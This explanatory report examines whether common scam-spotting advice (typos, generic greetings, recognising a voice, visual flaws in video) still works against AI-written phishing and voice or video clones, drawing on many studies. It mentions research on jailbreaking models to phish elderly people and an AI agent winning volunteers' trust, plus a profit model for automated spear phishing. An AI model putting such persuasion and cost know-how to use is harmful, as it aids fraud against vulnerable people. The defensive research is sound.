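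A CISA postcard dated January 2024, the month of the NCSC's warning, also lists misspelling and poor grammar as warning signs without qualification, as the 2021 edition did. By August 2025, CISA had archived a page called *Phishing Postcard*, probably for this card, under a general notice that archived material may be outdated. The notice can warn people who find the card through that page, but not those who already have a copy. Another federal website, for schools, was offering the postcard in January 2025.

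The NCSC's *How To Spot A Scam* begins its advice with "It used to be easier to spot scams", and gives bad spelling and grammar as an example of what people could once look for. It then asks readers to notice attempts at manipulation, such as a claim of authority, a deadline or a scarce offer, and to contact the organization directly if they have any doubts. Barracuda's finding that AI has not changed the level of urgency suggests that at least one of these signs, the deadline, has remained useful so far. Some consumer publishers go further. Checkbook's *Cybercriminals Using New Tricks to Disguise Their Phishing Attacks* tells readers that the advice about typos "no longer applies".

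### Whether to keep the advice

Kopriva disagrees. A customer had asked whether security courses should still cover typos, and that same month a phishing email posing as the file-sharing service WeTransfer arrived with two typos in the subject line and another in the body. Kopriva accepts that a good filter should have stopped it, but points out that many small businesses and small email providers don't have one. Their users are the most likely to see crude scams. Kopriva's post dates from October 2023, but crude scams have not disappeared since, and noticing a typo takes no technical knowledge, unlike checking where a link leads.

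The added benefit of the advice is less clear. Most fluent readers would notice three typos without being told to look, and the link in the WeTransfer email also led to an unrelated address. The advice protects only people who notice the mistakes, would have ignored them without the advice, and see nothing else wrong. People reading in a second language may not notice the mistakes.

The main harm is false reassurance, which in the earlier worked example let through 30 more scams in every 100 while mistakes were still a strong warning sign. CISA's argument about proofreaders makes this error more tempting, because someone who learns that real banks write carefully may conclude that a well-written message comes from a real bank. The Kenyan experiment found no such effect, but it only tested people in the minutes after they read the tips.

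The advice also harms honest people who write imperfectly. A bank may employ proofreaders, but a plumber, a landlord or a volunteer treasurer does not. Someone with dyslexia, or a colleague writing in a third language, may send a real invoice that looks like a scam to anyone who has learned the rule. Chester Wisniewski of the security company Sophos told Axios that real messages contain grammatical errors "because people are bad at writing", while ChatGPT "never gets it wrong". If that is true of the messages someone receives, errors now suggest to that person that a message is genuine. This is most likely with messages from individuals and least likely with messages from banks.

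The advice is probably worth keeping only in a narrower form. Mistakes in a message that claims to be from a large organization are a reason to distrust it, but correct spelling and grammar are no reason to trust any message. The point about correct writing matters more, and many older texts leave it out.

### Mistakes added on purpose

If readers come to associate perfect prose with AI, scammers could add a few mistakes to seem human. There is little evidence that they do this. Kopriva remarks that intentional typos "would not be unheard of" but gives no confirmed case, and *SoK* describes subtle imperfections without showing how common the practice is.

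The closest thing to a test of this advice was an accident in the experiment with 101 people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier account of that experiment, reports that the link was meant to cover a few words of an email, but in 11 of the 24 emails by human experts it ran on through the rest of the text. Eight of the 11 recipients clicked, and only one mentioned the error. The researchers suggest that a human mistake may have made the email look more genuine, or that the large link drew attention. A larger link is also easier to click, and 11 people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

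Scammers may be able to find useful mistakes by trial and error, without a theory about them. Barracuda found groups of AI-written emails that were reworded versions of one another, and believes attackers are testing which wording works best. If a misplaced comma brought in more money, this testing could reveal it.

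## Advice to trust messages that know your name and details

Publishers who warn about spelling often warn about the greeting too. AARP, the American membership organization for people over 50, lists "Dear Customer" as a sign of phishing because genuine companies usually address customers by name. In an older leaflet, *Phishing attacks*, NCSC asks readers whether an email uses their name or calls them "valued customer", "friend" or "colleague", since a vague greeting can mean the sender doesn't know them.

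Both publishers knew that some criminals research their targets. AARP describes spear phishing on the same page, and the NCSC leaflet explains that criminals use public information to make their emails convincing. But neither adds that such a criminal will know the recipient's name. A second AARP page, online in August 2026, is more categorical. It tells readers that fake account alerts that claim to come from companies such as Apple and Netflix will greet them generically or not at all. Anyone who takes that literally will conclude that an alert that uses their name is real.

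### The FTC's Netflix email

The FTC has used a fake Netflix email as a teaching example for years, but its comments on the greeting have changed. HotHardware's *FTC Warns Against Netflix Phishing Scam That Could Potentially Steal Your Identity* quotes an early version, which gave "Your name is missing" as a clue and noted that the scammer had written "Hi Dear". By December 2020, the FTC's *How to Recognize Phishing* explained that a business where the reader has an account probably wouldn't use a greeting like that. In June 2026 the FTC still listed the generic greeting first among three signs that the email was a scam, but it no longer explained why.

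Removing the explanation was a small improvement, because it encouraged readers to trust any message that used their name. The FTC did not replace it with a warning that scams also use names.

The steps after the example matter more than the example itself. The FTC asks readers whether they have an account with the company or know the person who wrote. If so, they should use a phone number or website they know is real, which protects a Netflix customer however the email greets them. If not, the FTC tells them to review the list of phishing signs. An email from a stranger that uses the reader's name and discusses their work would lack at least some of those signs, and AI has made such emails easy to produce.

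### What banks promise

Banks and payment companies present personal details as evidence that a message is genuine. Lloyds Bank, on its *Scam messages* page, promises to include the customer's name and the last four digits of an account "so you know our emails are genuine". In May 2024 NatWest promised to include a name or part of a postcode for the same reason, and Which? repeated the promise in *NatWest phishing scam*, a warning about fake NatWest emails. PayPal, in *How to identify fake messages*, tells customers that it will always use the full name on their account. Ulster Bank advises its customers to ignore unexpected generic emails because its own always contain personal details.

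If a bank keeps its promise to include the customer's name in every email, an email without the name did not come from the bank. Distrusting such emails is still good advice, even if criminals know their victims' names. But trusting an email because it contains the name becomes less safe as more criminals learn those names. Suppose an email has a 10% chance of being a scam and every genuine one contains the name. If 20% of scams also contain it, finding the name lowers the chance of a scam to 2.2%. If 90% of scams contain it, the chance falls only to 9.1%.

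If honest senders always include the reader's name, seeing it can't become a sign of a scam, because scams can't include it more often than honest messages do. That can happen only with a detail that honest senders include some of the time, such as a mention of the reader's holiday.

Some details are harder to obtain than others. A name is often part of the email address. The last four digits of an account number are better evidence that a message is genuine, but anyone who has paid money into the account may have them. For people who don't yet have an account, Lloyds Bank uses part of their postcode, which isn't secret. Which? warns elsewhere that scam emails may contain account numbers to seem genuine, and suggests checking them against one's records. This check would expose a scam that used a wrong number, but it can't confirm that a message is genuine, because a scammer may have the correct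 number.

Banks have no reason to stop using customers' names in emails, because customers could then no longer recognize a fake by its missing name. Banks could instead tell customers that an email without their name is fake, but that an email with it may be fake too.

### How much personal detail adds

*Engineered Persuasion* tested how convincing phishing emails become as they include more personal details, starting with the reader's name and job title. The researchers asked 180 American workers for facts about their jobs, had a language model write phishing emails from those facts, and showed each worker about eight of them. Every email referred to the workplace. Each level in the table adds details to the level above it.

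| Facts available for the email | Average rating for how convincing it was (0–100) | Said they would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace only, with a generic greeting | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Job duties | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| A coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The name and job title added 2.9 points (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 6.4), so they may have made no difference. All the facts together added 7.6 points, a clear effect. The participants knew that every email was phishing, so the ratings measure how plausible each email seemed, not how many people it would have fooled. Still, a generic greeting doesn't seem to have put people off much, even though they knew the email was fake.

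Personal detail came up in 61% of the workers' comments on what made an email convincing. One worker mentioned seeing "my company's name" and job role. But it also came up in 31% of the comments on what made an email unconvincing, often because the detail was vague or wrong. When one email told a worker to bring lesson plans, the worker replied, "I don't do lesson plans". Of the 62 comments about how a message arrived, 58 counted against the email, for example because a colleague would have shared the document in Microsoft Teams.

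Among responses other than opening the link, the share of people who would report the email fell from 37% at the lowest level of personal detail to 28% at the highest, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If people do the same at home, services that rely on public reports will hear less about personalized scams than about crude ones.

### Why criminals used to save research for rich targets

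Personal details made phishing more effective even before chatbots existed. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* cites an experiment in which information from people's social networks raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. Yet criminals rarely used such details, probably because of the cost. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* quotes a Barracuda estimate that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails, although it was linked to 66% of data breaches.

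*expected profit per target = success rate × gain − cost of research and writing*

Suppose a person charges $10 to research a target and write a scam email, and 2 in 1,000 such emails bring in money. Suppose software does the same job for 3 cents, but only 1 in 1,000 of its emails succeeds. All these figures are invented except the 3 cents.

| Target | Gain if the scam succeeds | Expected profit, written by hand | Expected profit, written by software |
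|---|---|---|---|
| Executive who can approve payments | $50,000 | $90.00 | $49.97 |
| Owner of a small business | $8,000 | $6.00 | $7.97 |
| Retired teacher | $1,000 | –$8.00 | $0.97 |
| Student | $100 | –$9.80 | $0.07 |

An email breaks even when the gain from a successful one equals the email's cost divided by its success rate. That is $5,000 for the email written by hand and $30 for the one written by software. The criminal would still pay a person to research anyone worth more than about $10,000, but software makes it profitable for the first time to send personal emails to people worth between $30 and $5,000.

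Criminals can also send everyone the same generic email for almost nothing. If 4 in 10,000 generic emails succeed, the extra 3 cents for personalization is worth paying whenever the gain is above $50. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) made this argument early. It estimated that generic phishing was still cheapest, but that full automation made personalized emails only slightly more expensive, so criminals would have reason to switch to these more effective emails.

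The 3 cents figure comes from *A Large-Scale Study* and includes web searches and rented computing power. An expert who wrote similar emails by hand for the study spent seven minutes on each. Neither the 3 cents nor the formula covers getting past spam filters, answering people who reply, or moving stolen money without being caught. Cheaper writing does not reduce the cost of moving the money, which may matter more than the other two costs for small thefts.

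### Emails built from public posts

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* shows what phishers can produce with little research into their targets. The researchers had five language models write 17,916 phishing emails based on recent posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. They showed a sample of the emails to 70 American volunteers and sent none to the account holders.

Half the volunteers saw scams from a set of 35 written by AI, and the other half saw scams from a set of 35 reported phishing emails. Both groups also saw genuine emails from the American energy company Enron. Three people rated each scam. On a scale from 1 to 5, the reported scams scored 4.44 for suspicion and the AI-written ones 2.75. People who saw the AI-written scams gave the genuine emails 3.11, so on average they found the scams slightly less suspicious than real messages.

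Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal aroused less suspicion. The correlation was −0.49, where −1 would mean that a more personal email was always less suspicious and 0 would mean no relation. With so few emails, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −0.7. The same volunteers rated both qualities, so someone who found an email convincing overall may have rated it both more personal and less suspicious. The type of scam could also explain part of the pattern, because threats, romantic approaches and offers of a reward for information aroused the most suspicion and may be harder to personalize.

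The volunteers were also rating emails about other people, so they could see that an email mentioned a birthday but couldn't tell whether the date was right. A real target would notice a wrong detail and might be more impressed by a correct one, so the ratings could be too high or too low. Because the volunteers rated screenshots, their ratings can't be used to estimate losses.

The researchers also scored Enron emails on the same measure of personalization. About 28% contained personal detail, compared with about 85% of the AI-written scams and 8.6% of the reported ones. The likelihood ratio of personal detail is therefore about 0.3 for the reported scams and 3 for the AI-written ones. If Enron's emails were typical of genuine email, personal detail would start to suggest a scam once about a quarter of phishing emails were written by AI in this style. The earlier estimate was more than half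 because it assumed that 50% of genuine emails contained personal detail.

That is only a rough guide, because the Enron emails are more than 20 years old and mostly about work, while a sister's emails probably contain far more personal detail. The 8.6% is also strangely low, given that the researchers had already selected these emails as spear phishing, which they define as personalized. They may have scored personalization strictly.

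### Experiments that counted clicks

An early experiment by the security researcher Heiding and colleagues found that people wrote better phishing emails than AI did. According to *A Large-Scale Study*, the experiment had 112 participants, and GPT-4's emails got clicks from up to 44% of recipients, compared with up to 79% for emails by human experts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the group's 2024 experiment with 101 people, in which the gap had closed. Software that researched each target and wrote the email without help had a 54% click rate, level with the human experts. With a person's help, it reached 56%. The software's profiles of its targets were accurate in 88% of cases. Each group had about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54% could be from roughly 35% to 72%. The experiment therefore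 shows that the personalized emails did much better than the control emails, but not that AI was exactly as good as the experts.

In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The paper calls these people "compromised", but the link only took them to a page that explained the study. The one email printed in full offers free coffee at a charity event, and its only personal detail is the recipient's name. Since nobody received a version without a name, the experiment can't show whether the name helped. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

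One of the 12 was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in a real scam. The bank had declined the payment.

*A Large-Scale Study*, published in 2026, describes the largest and most realistic experiment. The researchers ran it with 7,741 employees of a German university as part of routine security training.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
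| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalized, written by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalized, written by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The study's 10.0% click rate for the AI-written personalized emails is a share of emails sent, while its other rates are shares of emails delivered. The study concludes that personalization almost tripled the click rate. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, reports a 2.4-fold increase.

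Both figures are probably too high. The researchers could personalize emails only for employees with information online, but they sent most of the generic emails to employees without any. The 600 employees who had information online but received generic emails are a fairer comparison. Their click rates averaged about 5% for the generic email written by a person and 7% for the one written by AI, which suggests that personalization raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Personal detail may not explain all of that increase, because the emails also differed in topic. The generic email written by a person asked for a password reset, much like the university's earlier training emails, while the personalized ones were mostly about topics like conferences and research collaborations.

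More information did not make the AI's emails more effective. Among employees with the least information online, 12.7% clicked, compared with 6.3% of those with the most. The researchers found that the AI paraphrased long profiles and drifted from the specific facts in them. People with a large online presence may also be warier of email, though their click rates on generic emails were only slightly lower. The human expert had the same information as the AI and got more than twice as many clicks per email, perhaps by choosing one detail that fit. But this was only one expert, writing to 100 people.

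The study could understate how often people click in real attacks. The researchers had warned everyone a week earlier that training emails were coming, and they used small language models that ran on their own computers. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. Arranging for the emails to bypass the university's spam filter could have raised the click rates, but the effect may have been small, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it.

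### Rapport as a kind of personal detail

A criminal who sends a personalized email has to find facts about the victim first, but in a romance scam the victim supplies them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed a trafficking survivor from a scam compound in Myanmar who had to learn each target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The scammers then decided whether the target was worth pursuing. After a few weeks, a scammer may know more about the victim than the bank does, so checking that a message greets the victim by name does not help.

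This kind of personalization takes a lot of labor. In one operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust, and the rest included the senior staff who took the money. Workers drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts, as Herley's argument would predict, but cheap software would give them less reason to do so.

All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onward described using ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish their tone and draft replies. None reported that AI was running whole scams. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. That obstacle would weaken if AI became cheaper.

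The researchers also tested whether AI could win people's trust. For a week, 22 volunteers texted each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent. On the seventh day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The volunteers also said they trusted the AI more, with one describing it as "a very good listener", and sent it most of their messages.

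A difference of six people is small, and ten others had left the study before the end. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for puzzles and one for productivity, so some volunteers may have preferred one app. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training who chatted as part of their jobs, and professional scammers might have done better. Installing a free app is also a much smaller commitment than sending savings to someone. The experiment does show that an AI could keep up a friendship for a week with people who had agreed to talk to it.

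When the AI forgot one volunteer's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse. Once people trusted their partner, they did not stay suspicious for long, even when it failed the name check.

Warnings from relatives often fail at this stage too. *I Don't Think It's a Scam* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to analyze 13,082 Reddit posts about scams against older people. Of the posts about romance scams, 73% described persistent contact and 65% described romantic flattery. Across all types of scam, 3,979 posts recorded how the older person reacted to a warning, and in 68% of these the person resisted it or stayed involved. This was more common in romance and investment scams than in phishing. The true share is probably lower, because families whose warnings work have less reason to ask strangers for help.

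The paper takes its title from a grandfather who dismissed a police warning. He said his bank sent alerts even for small withdrawals, and took this as a reason to believe nothing was wrong.

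## Advice to recognize a voice or look for flaws in a video

For most of the telephone's history, recognizing a voice was a good way to check who was calling. Fraudsters could find out a grandson's name and where he was studying, but few could sound like him. Employees relied on voices too. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) gives the example of an employee who follows an instruction because "I recognized my boss's voice on the phone".

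Some banks have used software to recognize customers by voice. Typically, the bank records a customer speaking, converts the recording to numbers that describe the voice, and compares later callers with those numbers. *Hello, It's Me* (2021) reported that synthetic speech could easily fool speaker-recognition systems then in use. By December 2024 the FBI was warning that criminals had used AI-generated audio to get into bank accounts, though it did not say how often or at which banks.

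### What a clone needs

Voice-cloning software first reduces a recording to a description of the voice, including its tone, accent and rhythm. It then turns typed text or a recording of somebody else into speech that fits this description, so it can produce sentences the real person never said.

Voice-cloning software needs much less audio than it used to. An expert quoted by AARP says that cloning a voice for a scam took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and now takes three seconds. Researchers usually use more. A study at Queen Mary University of London used about four minutes per speaker. A co-leader of the study says in the university's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* that the work took "minimal expertise" and "almost no money". Many people have posted four minutes of video online without thinking of it as a security risk.

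### Whose voice it is, and whether a human is speaking

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) describes two experiments with recordings of 220 American speakers and clones of their voices. The clips averaged 5.4 seconds. In the first experiment, 304 people heard two clips at a time and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be clones.

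| Pair of clips | Typical (median) share of pairs that a listener called the same person |
|---|---|
| One real speaker, twice | 100% |
| A real speaker and a clone of that speaker | 83% |
| Two real speakers with similar voices | 11% |

In the second experiment, 300 other people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI-generated. They were right about 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

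Press reports often quote the two main results together, as 80% and 60%, but they measure different things. Listeners judged whose voice they heard in the first experiment and whether a human had produced it in the second. A listener who says that a clone sounds like Tom is right, and is mistaken only if they conclude that Tom is on the phone.

By a rough calculation, recognizing a relative's voice protects people much less against clones than against human impostors. Suppose that a call from a "relative" has a 10% chance of being a scam, and treat the medians in the table as the chance that the person who answers accepts the voice. If all the scammers are human impostors with similar voices, recognizing the voice lowers the chance of a scam from 10% to 1.2%. If they all use clones, the chance falls only to 8.5%. Listening for signs of AI would help slightly more against clones. At the rates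 in the second experiment, deciding that a voice is human lowers the chance from 10% to about 6%.

Professionals can confuse the two questions as well. When a court has to decide whether a suspect made a recorded threat, a forensic voice examiner compares the recording with a known sample of the suspect's speech. Software estimates how much better the recording fits the same speaker than a different one, and a score above 1 favors the same speaker. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) gave this task to an examiner in the Czech Republic. Four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388, and two of the four clones from a modern commercial service scored 14.9 and 32.7. The examiner knew that some recordings were synthetic and had been told to consider that possibility, but flagged neither of these two clones. One of them had an average pitch well above the real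 speaker's.

The same examiner and a colleague had earlier listened to the recordings without any tools. They were two of the only three people in the country who routinely did such work at the time. The first examiner correctly accepted all 16 genuine Czech sentences but caught only 4 of the 16 sentences in the fully cloned commercial recordings. The second caught all 16 cloned sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine ones fake. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 20 and 21 out of 32, but they differed in response bias, as the readers of phishing emails did in the eye-tracking study. Neither examiner was highly confident about any wrong answer.

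### Better clones and warier listeners

An early large test gave more encouraging results. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech in English or Mandarin to 529 people, who spotted 73% of the fakes. Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. According to Scimex's *People struggle to identify speech deepfakes even after training* (2023), the synthesis software was not the most advanced available even then, and the listeners knew they would hear fakes. Mai and colleagues concluded that training people to detect synthetic speech was unrealistic.

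The Queen Mary study, *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), used newer clones. Fifty British listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, which was not reliably better than chance at telling them apart. In a second experiment, 50 other listeners called 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices human. Another group did much better with AI voices that did not copy anyone, calling only 41% of them human. Copying a particular person seems to have made a voice sound more human as well as more familiar.

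The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings, including the human ones. This made the comparison fair but took away clues that a listener might use on a real call. Each voice also spoke only one sentence.

In the largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged whether speech was real or came from one of 138 synthesis systems. They identified fakes about as accurately as players of a similar game in 2021, but accuracy on real voices had dropped from 73% to 64%. The hardest fakes came from commercial systems, which criminals can easily buy access to, and players caught 61% of them.

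| Study | Fakes called fake | Real voices called real | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version of the game, 2021 | 73% | 73% | 1.2 |
| Müller and Choong | 71% | 64% | 0.9 |
| Barrington and colleagues | 61% | 67% | 0.7 |
| Lavan and colleagues, first experiment with clones | 42% | 62% | 0.1 |

The d′ in the last row comes from the study, and the others are calculated from the percentages. The studies used different recordings and software, so the rows do not show a trend over time.

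Since 2021, listeners have probably become warier and fakes harder to detect. Müller and Choong conclude instead that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in fake speech and are only more skeptical of all speech. If that were the whole explanation, players would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more real voices. A signal detection calculation suggests that, at the 2021 level of sensitivity, players who accepted 64% of real voices would have caught about 80% of the fakes, but they caught 71%. Two of the three collections of real recordings were also newer than the 2021 game, so a change in the real voices may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

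Practice helped a little. Players learned the right answer after every clip, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15, then leveled off at around 20. Some of that rise may have come from weaker players quitting. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to cloned voices but did not help them tell cloned voices from real ones.

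The widely quoted 62% average for detecting fake audio comes from a review of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out that the audio figure rests on only eight results and is very uncertain. The average also combines crude synthetic speech with good clones, so it cannot predict how well someone will detect the clone a particular criminal uses.

### People who know the speaker

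Nearly all these listeners were judging strangers' voices. A mother who has heard her son speak for thousands of hours might notice something wrong that a stranger would miss. *Hello, It's Me* found that people distinguished real speech from synthetic speech more easily when they knew the speaker better, though the synthetic speech was made with 2021 technology.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, people rated clones of a friend's voice as less trustworthy than real recordings, or about equally trustworthy, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. Friends may therefore hear a difference, but the experiment did not ask them to decide whether a call was genuine. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 studies, including one in which people who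 heard a clone of a professor they knew recognized it as a clone only 37% of the time.

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) came closest to a real scam. Its researchers cloned the voice of one person in each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, then used the clone to call the other person from what appeared to be the first person's number. The calls were highly persuasive. Seven pairs are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study shows that knowing someone well is not a dependable defense. The participants thought the scam would work best as a family emergency, and the only immediate defense they could suggest was a code word.

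A real emergency call would differ from all these tests. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in an earlier version of their paper, note that their listeners were concentrating on the voice and that people on a real call may be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a simple memory task to do while they listened, and found that it did not generally make them worse at spotting clones. But a memory task is very different from hearing that a grandchild is in jail. The caller also has an excuse for a voice that sounds wrong, because people who are crying or injured don't sound like themselves.

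### What the FBI tells people to listen for

The FBI gave its advice about tone and word choice in December 2024 and repeated it in a July 2026 notice warning about criminals who pose as FBI staff and offer to recover lost money.

| | December 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Voices | Listen closely to tone and word choice | The same, because clones "can sound nearly identical" |
| Images and video | Look for distorted hands or feet, unrealistic teeth or eyes, wrong shadows, watermarks, lag and unrealistic movements | Nearly the same list, with "unrealistic facial features" in place of teeth and eyes |
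| How hard AI content is to identify | It "can be difficult" | It is "often difficult" |
| When a caller's identity is in doubt | Hang up and call a number found independently; agree on a family code word in advance | Contact security officials or the FBI |

The newer notice advises listening closely because a clone can sound nearly identical to the real person, but for the same reason, someone who listens closely and hears nothing wrong has learned very little. The notice acknowledges that AI-generated content is hard to identify, but it omits the code word and the instruction to hang up and call back, possibly because it deals with fake officials more than fake relatives. The advice it gives instead is awkward in a warning about FBI impersonators, since a victim who already believes the caller is an agent may just ask the caller.

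Advice about word choice is easier to defend than advice about tone. Cloning software copies how a person sounds, but the criminal still has to supply the words, and a father may notice if the caller says "Father" when his daughter has never called him that. A criminal who has read her messages could avoid that mistake.

Tone misled listeners in a small test that used scam scripts. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, had two American men and two AI voices read the openings of four scam calls, such as a warning from a bank or news of a prize. The scripts gave every voice the same "uh" and "um". Twenty-two listeners classified only 37.5% of the clips correctly, worse than guessing. Most took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They cited pauses, filler words, rhythm and emotion as their reasons.

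A score that far below 50% means that the listeners heard a real difference but misinterpreted it, at least for these clips. A natural-sounding delivery would then suggest an AI voice rather than a human one. The result may not hold for other voices, because there were only four speakers and two of them were people reading scripted hesitations aloud, which can easily sound unnatural. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones of anyone the listeners knew.

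Other clues that listeners use may be no better. In the experiments by Barrington and colleagues, people mentioned background noise 79 times when explaining their judgments, but the amount of noise did not significantly affect their accuracy. In a follow-up with 30 people, accuracy rose somewhat with the length of the clip, and the researchers suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to keep them talking. They describe this finding as provisional because the longer clips also tended to contain more spontaneous speech. Questions might also help because a stranger may not know the answers.

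Advice to listen closely also doesn't help people who cannot hear well. About 15% of American adults report some difficulty hearing, according to *What I See is What I Hear* (2026). The study tested 80 people with different levels of hearing on fake videos. When only the sound was fake, hard-of-hearing participants did as well as hearing ones, but detection depended on how much of the sound people could access.

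### Hands, shadows and other visual flaws

A distorted hand is good evidence that an image is fake, because photographs of real people rarely show six fingers. But the absence of flaws is only weak evidence that an image is real, as with the absence of spelling mistakes in a message.

Visual flaws can also disappear faster than spelling mistakes did. Fraudsters had to decide to use a chatbot before their grammar improved. A distorted hand is a fault in the software, so once developers fix it, every criminal who uses the new version benefits, even without having read any advice. Developers also have the most reason to fix well-known faults.

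Tests on cloned voices give a rough measure of how quickly this can happen. The two Czech examiners caught 94% of the English sentences in full recordings from a 2022 open-source cloning tool, but only 65% of those from a 2024 commercial service. For video, the evidence is mostly expert opinion. An expert told AARP in 2025 that people might be unable to detect fake videos "as soon as midyear". Techlicious, in an article on the FBI's 2025 figures, says that obvious visual cues are disappearing along with bad grammar. The FBI's list of things to look for hardly changed between December 2024 and July 2026, a long time in the development of video software.

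Lavan and colleagues cite several studies in which people judged still images of AI-generated faces to be human more often than photographs of real people. If that holds for the profile pictures that scammers use, viewers who trust a face because it looks human would do worse than chance. Lavan and colleagues looked for the same effect in voices and did not find it overall, though some voice clones sounded more real than the people they copied.

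People have done better with video in some tests. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran five experiments with 2,215 participants for *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (2024). Barrington and colleagues give the participants' accuracy as consistently 80% or more. The speakers were politicians, whose faces and way of speaking most viewers knew well. But fakes with synthetic voices were harder to spot than the same fakes with voice actors, so better voice clones can make a video more convincing even if the picture stays the same.

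Several items on the FBI's list also appear in genuine calls. A weak connection causes lag and jerky movement, background blur can hide half a hand, and a desk lamp casts strange shadows. These features would therefore be only modest evidence of a fake, even if every fake contained them. A visible watermark from an AI tool is much stronger evidence, but its absence doesn't show that a video is real, because a criminal can choose a tool that doesn't add one.

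### The Arup video call

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with people who appeared to be senior colleagues. Müller and Choong list the theft among the attacks that cloned voices have made possible. According to the Hong Kong police, it began when someone posing as the chief financial officer in Britain messaged the employee to request a secret transaction. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call where the chief financial officer and several other colleagues looked and sounded right, and made 15 transfers. Only after contacting head office did the employee discover that everyone else on the call was fake.

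The employee was right to be suspicious of a message that asked for secrecy and money. The video call caused the harm because it seemed to be a stronger check than rereading the message. But the criminals had arranged the call too, so it was no more independent of them than the message.

Seeing several colleagues on the call probably made the employee's misjudgment worse. Suppose the employee thought the message had a 70% chance of being a scam, and believed that a familiar face was five times as likely to appear on a genuine call as on a fake one. Seeing one colleague would lower the chance of a scam to 32%. Seeing four would lower it to 0.4%, but only if each face were independent evidence. Criminals who can fake one colleague can usually fake four, so the chance should have stayed close to 32%. Even 32% is too low if fake faces are easier to make than the employee believed.

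The police thought the criminals had prepared the footage in advance from public videos. The fake colleagues mostly gave instructions and hardly interacted with the employee, so asking them a few questions might have exposed the fraud. That weakness may not last, since the FBI warns in both notices that criminals now create fake executives for live video chats. No recording is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the picture contained flaws that a careful viewer would have caught. The employee recognized the people on the screen and so had little reason to look for flaws.

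### How common voice-clone scams are

Victims of AI-related distress scams reported losing about $5 million in 2025, a tiny part of the FBI's total, but Techlicious reports that the FBI expects callers to imitate a wider range of relatives and friends. Figures from AARP suggest a steep rise. Microsoft researchers analyzed 531,000 fraud reports and found a 20-fold increase from 2023 to 2025 in scams that victims described as using AI, for example because of a realistic voice or video. The number of these scams may still be small if it was very small in 2023, and people became much more likely to suspect AI over those years. Like the FBI's figures, these depend on what victims believed.

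The best-known case shows how hard it is to check whether a scam call used a cloned voice. In 2023 an Arizona mother, Jennifer DeStefano, heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter crying on the phone, and then a man who demanded $1 million and later $50,000. The daughter was safe. Futurism's *AI Kidnapping* quotes DeStefano as saying, "It was completely her voice." In a database run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, the entry *AI Voice Cloning Used in Kidnapping Scam Against Arizona Mother* (2023) classifies the call as an AI incident. AI wrote the classification, which cites the mention of cloning in news reports. Malwarebytes' *Is AI being used for virtual kidnapping scams?* is more cautious and says the criminals had "supposedly" used AI.

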